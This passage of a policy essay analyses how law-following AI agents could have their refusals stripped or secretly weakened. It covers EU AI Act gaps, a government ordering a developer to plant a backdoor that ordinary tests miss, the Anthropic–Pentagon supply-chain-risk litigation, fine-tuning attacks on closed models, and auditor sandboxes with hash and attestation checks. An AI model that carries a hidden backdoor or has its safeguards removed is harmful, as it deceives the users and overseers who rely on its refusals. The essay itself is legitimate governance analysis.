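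The compute threshold may not settle every case. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes it as a rule of thumb. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A lawyer could argue that removing a very capable model's refusals raises its systemic risk, however little computing that takes. That argument would be much harder to make about a modest model that a city uses to process benefit claims.

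Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may cover models they never release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. But these powers are of little use against someone the law does not count as a provider.

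ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes how the EU also widened its restrictions in 2026 on non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. People often make such material with models stripped of their safeguards, but a rule against the material doesn't forbid owning the model.

A European benefits office would face separate rules, because the EU AI Act classes AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on its provider's duties, regardless of how much the modification cost. Those rules might apply to a director who replaced the agent with a copy stripped of its refusals, but Botmonster Tech's *EU AI Act rules and deadlines for developers in 2026* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them until December 2027. Until then, the main legal constraint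 on the director would be the confidentiality law she already planned to break.

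## Governments that can compel the developer, and what secrecy changes

A national security service that wants the benefits records can secretly order the company that trained the model to weaken the next version's refusals. How much the service gains depends largely on whether the company has published the weights.

If a model's weights are secret, outsiders generally can't make a copy with the refusals removed unless they steal the weights. But a company that hosts the model on its own servers can switch all its customers to a version with weakened refusals overnight. Customers have only the company's word that it hasn't done so, and a company under a secrecy order will give the same assurance as one that nobody has approached.

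Once the weights are public, the company can't recall or alter other people's copies. Tse and colleagues count this as a drawback because it makes flaws harder to repair. But it also slows the spread of a bad update, since a city can keep its old version while outsiders test the new one.

Suppose 500 offices use the model, each office's records are worth $1 million to the service, and the order costs the service $5 million in legal work and political risk. If the company hosts a closed model and obeys, the service gains $500 million. With an open model, suppose outsiders have an 80% chance of catching the change before any office installs it, and 40% of offices install it if outsiders miss it. The expected gain falls to $40 million, which is still eight times the cost. The order is worthwhile unless being caught would cost the service about another $44 million or more.

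A careful intelligence service would ask for a backdoor, which ordinary tests would probably miss. A city that kept using a version released before the order would avoid the backdoor too, but it would miss genuine fixes.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, reached two federal courts. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to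 drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department said it needed Claude for every lawful purpose and that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had suggested that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

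On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from certain contracts, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. The formal designation, issued on 3 March, relied on two statutes that must be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington, D.C.

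In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and that it had not first given the company a chance to respond. The statute in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read it as covering covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms. The government had conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

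The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that it would not have kept negotiating if its real complaint had been the company's speech. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the negotiations. The day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close", which she found hard to reconcile with the government believing Anthropic was a saboteur. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

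In the Washington case, by contrast, the appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation. At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The department reaffirmed its decision in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

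On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supported regulating AI.

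*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read the word "manipulate" as not requiring a bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for its conduct did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable.

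The two rulings concern separate designations, so Anthropic's win in California did not remove the one that the Washington court upheld. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

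### Why the majority's concern matters for refusals

The department wanted Anthropic to allow every use the department considered lawful, but Anthropic's two limits applied even to lawful uses. A law-following agent would have no reason of its own to refuse a lawful order that crossed either limit. The limits were contract terms, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model.

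The majority also relied on what Anthropic trains into Claude. If a developer's motive doesn't matter, by that reasoning a company that trains an agent to refuse illegal orders might count as a supply-chain risk too. The company could reply that it was withholding nothing the department was entitled to. But the agent would sometimes refuse an order that the department's lawyers had approved, and the company would then be defending the agent's reading of the law against the government's. Developers that want government contracts could avoid that dispute by training weaker refusals, even if no one ordered them to.

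The majority was concerned that a developer decides, before delivering a model, what it will and won't do. This is a risk to the operations of a government that distrusts the developer. It is also a risk to a benefits recipient who distrusts the government, because the government could use the developer's influence for its own ends. Neither the government nor the recipient has much reason to rely on the developer's word.

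A powerful customer can check a lot about a model even when its weights are secret. The Northern District of California found that Claude does not change once it is running on the department's systems, and that Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic has to supply a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. By the end of the case, the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and argued instead that a future version might contain a hidden change that was hard to detect.

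The security service's plan against the city depends on the same weakness. If the city could test and reject new versions, it would have some of the protection that open weights offer. But few cities have the Pentagon's bargaining power, and the recipients whose records are at stake would still have to trust the city's account of the results.

If the model had been open, the department could have removed refusals it disliked without Anthropic's agreement or the Defense Production Act, and the public might never have heard of the disagreement. When the weights are secret, the developer's objection can force the government into a public court case. The objection is less of an obstacle if the government can use other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many, none of which had raised such concerns.

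### "We cannot comply"

A developer might try to protect itself by making obedience impossible. Some people have tried this with asset protection trusts. The owner hands property to a trustee, sometimes in another country, under terms that can forbid the trustee to follow instructions the owner gives under duress. If a court later orders the owner to bring the money back, the owner passes on the order, the trustee refuses, and the owner tells the court that compliance is impossible.

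In the United States, someone who disobeys a court order can be punished for contempt, but proving that they were unable to obey is ordinarily a complete defence. The trust is meant to secure that defence by leaving the person unable to obey the order, much as a time lock leaves bank staff unable to open the vault for a robber.

Judges have responded by requiring the owner to meet a high standard of proof, which makes the defence harder to use. Courts could go further by announcing in advance that they will not excuse an inability that people create for themselves. That would remove much of the reason for creating one, but it could be unfair to a person who set up the arrangement for another purpose and did not expect it to block a court order.

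An AI agent could take the trustee's place. A principal might want an agent that detects and ignores instructions given under duress, which would help if a gang were threatening the principal. But if the agent also ignored instructions that a court had compelled, it would help the principal evade the law. A law-following agent therefore has to tell extortion from a lawful order, even though the principal may be equally unwilling in both cases.

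The defense "we cannot comply" usually fails for a developer that has the weights, because it can cheaply retrain them. The defense can be true for someone whose money is held by a trustee abroad, since the trustee can keep it from them. If the developer had published the weights, deleting its own copy would not help, because it could download them again.

After publication, the developer can truthfully make a narrower claim, that it can't change the copies other people already have. A court might be slow to treat publication as evasion, because companies publish weights for ordinary commercial and scientific reasons. But a government could still order the developer to weaken the next version, or to hand over the key it uses to sign new versions. The developer could truthfully say that it cannot weaken the city's agent only if somebody beyond its control had to approve each version before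 the city could install it.

### Closed models that customers can retrain

Secrecy does not always prevent customers from removing refusals either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that a closed model is vulnerable whenever its developer lets customers fine-tune it, and says that most commercial providers do. Its evidence is the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which doesn't show how well providers now screen what customers submit. The director could still plausibly remove the refusals of the city's agent by paying the developer to fine-tune it on examples she had chosen.

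She would be taking a larger risk than with an open model, though, because the developer could read her examples, test the altered model before she used it, and withdraw it later. These checks are useful against a director who acts alone, but offer little protection if a government has already compelled the developer to help her.

The paper argues more broadly that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative moves its use to places where nobody can monitor it. It cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that staff ignore bans on chatbots, but it is weak evidence that keeping weights secret leads to more agents that don't refuse to break the law.

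Its point about dependence is stronger. It cites a 2024 study that found only 30 countries had public cloud regions with the graphics chips AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters. A city elsewhere that rents a closed model may therefore depend on a foreign company and on any government that can compel that company. Open weights let the city run a model, perhaps a smaller one, on its own machines, where no foreign government can alter it by giving orders to the developer. The city's own national government may still be able to give the city orders.

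### Letting only auditors see the weights

Developers have options between publishing the weights and keeping them secret. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could stay fully open. For the most capable ones, a developer could let vetted researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Or researchers could experiment on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can't obtain the weights.

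Özcan and colleagues mainly worry about dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons. But the same arrangements might let auditors check a law-following agent without giving the director a copy whose refusals could be removed. The table compares these arrangements.

| Who gets access to the weights | Who can verify the refusal | Who can strip the model | Whom a government would compel to weaken the city's agent secretly |
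|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | The developer, and to some extent customers who can insist on tests | The developer, and customers if it sells fine-tuning | The developer |
| Auditors in a sandbox | The developer and the auditors | The developer, and customers if it sells fine-tuning | The developer, and any auditor who might report the change |
| Auditors who download the file | The developer and the auditors | The developer, the auditors, and anyone who gets the file from them | The developer, and any auditor who might report the change |
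| Everyone | Anyone with enough computing power | Anyone with enough computing power | The developer, or whoever controls the city's copy, but outsiders may notice a changed release |

Letting auditors download the weights creates a risk of leaks. Suppose 20 auditors hold the file, and each has a 2% chance per year of leaking it or losing it to a thief. The chance of at least one leak is about 33% in the first year and 70% within three years. After a leak, criminals could remove the model's refusals, while a newspaper or a claimants' association might hesitate to test a stolen file. The public would then have most of the disadvantages of open weights and few of the benefits. Legal terms may not prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues note that people allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

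A sandbox makes leaks less likely, but the developer controls what is in it. The developer could show the auditors a model that refuses and send the city one that doesn't. To prevent this, the auditors could publish a cryptographic hash of the file they tested, and the city could use attestation to check that its hardware is running the same file. The sandbox would also have to let auditors fine-tune the model and read its internal activity. Otherwise they would learn little more than an ordinary customer could.

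A government can also order auditors to keep quiet. If it can silence all of them, their approval is no more credible than the developer's word. Suppose the city uses five auditors in different countries, and the government has a 50% chance of silencing each one, independently of the others. It then has about a 3% chance of silencing all five. If all five work under the same government, a single secrecy order might silence them all.

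Adding auditors makes the group harder to silence, but it also makes a leak more likely if each one has a copy of the weights. For an agent that has to withstand government pressure, many auditors working in a sandbox are probably better than a few who download the weights, provided that some of them are outside that government's reach.

A gang deciding whether to threaten the city could not repeat the auditors' tests, so it would have to trust the auditors. It would also have no copy of the model to practise on, which would make its attacks harder to prepare. If the auditors had a good record, the gang might well believe them, and secrecy would reduce the city's credibility only a little.

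Keeping this one model secret achieves much less against the director, since she can install a different one. The city stops her if it controls which model can open its database, whether or not the weights are public. It then gives up less by choosing a model that anyone can inspect.
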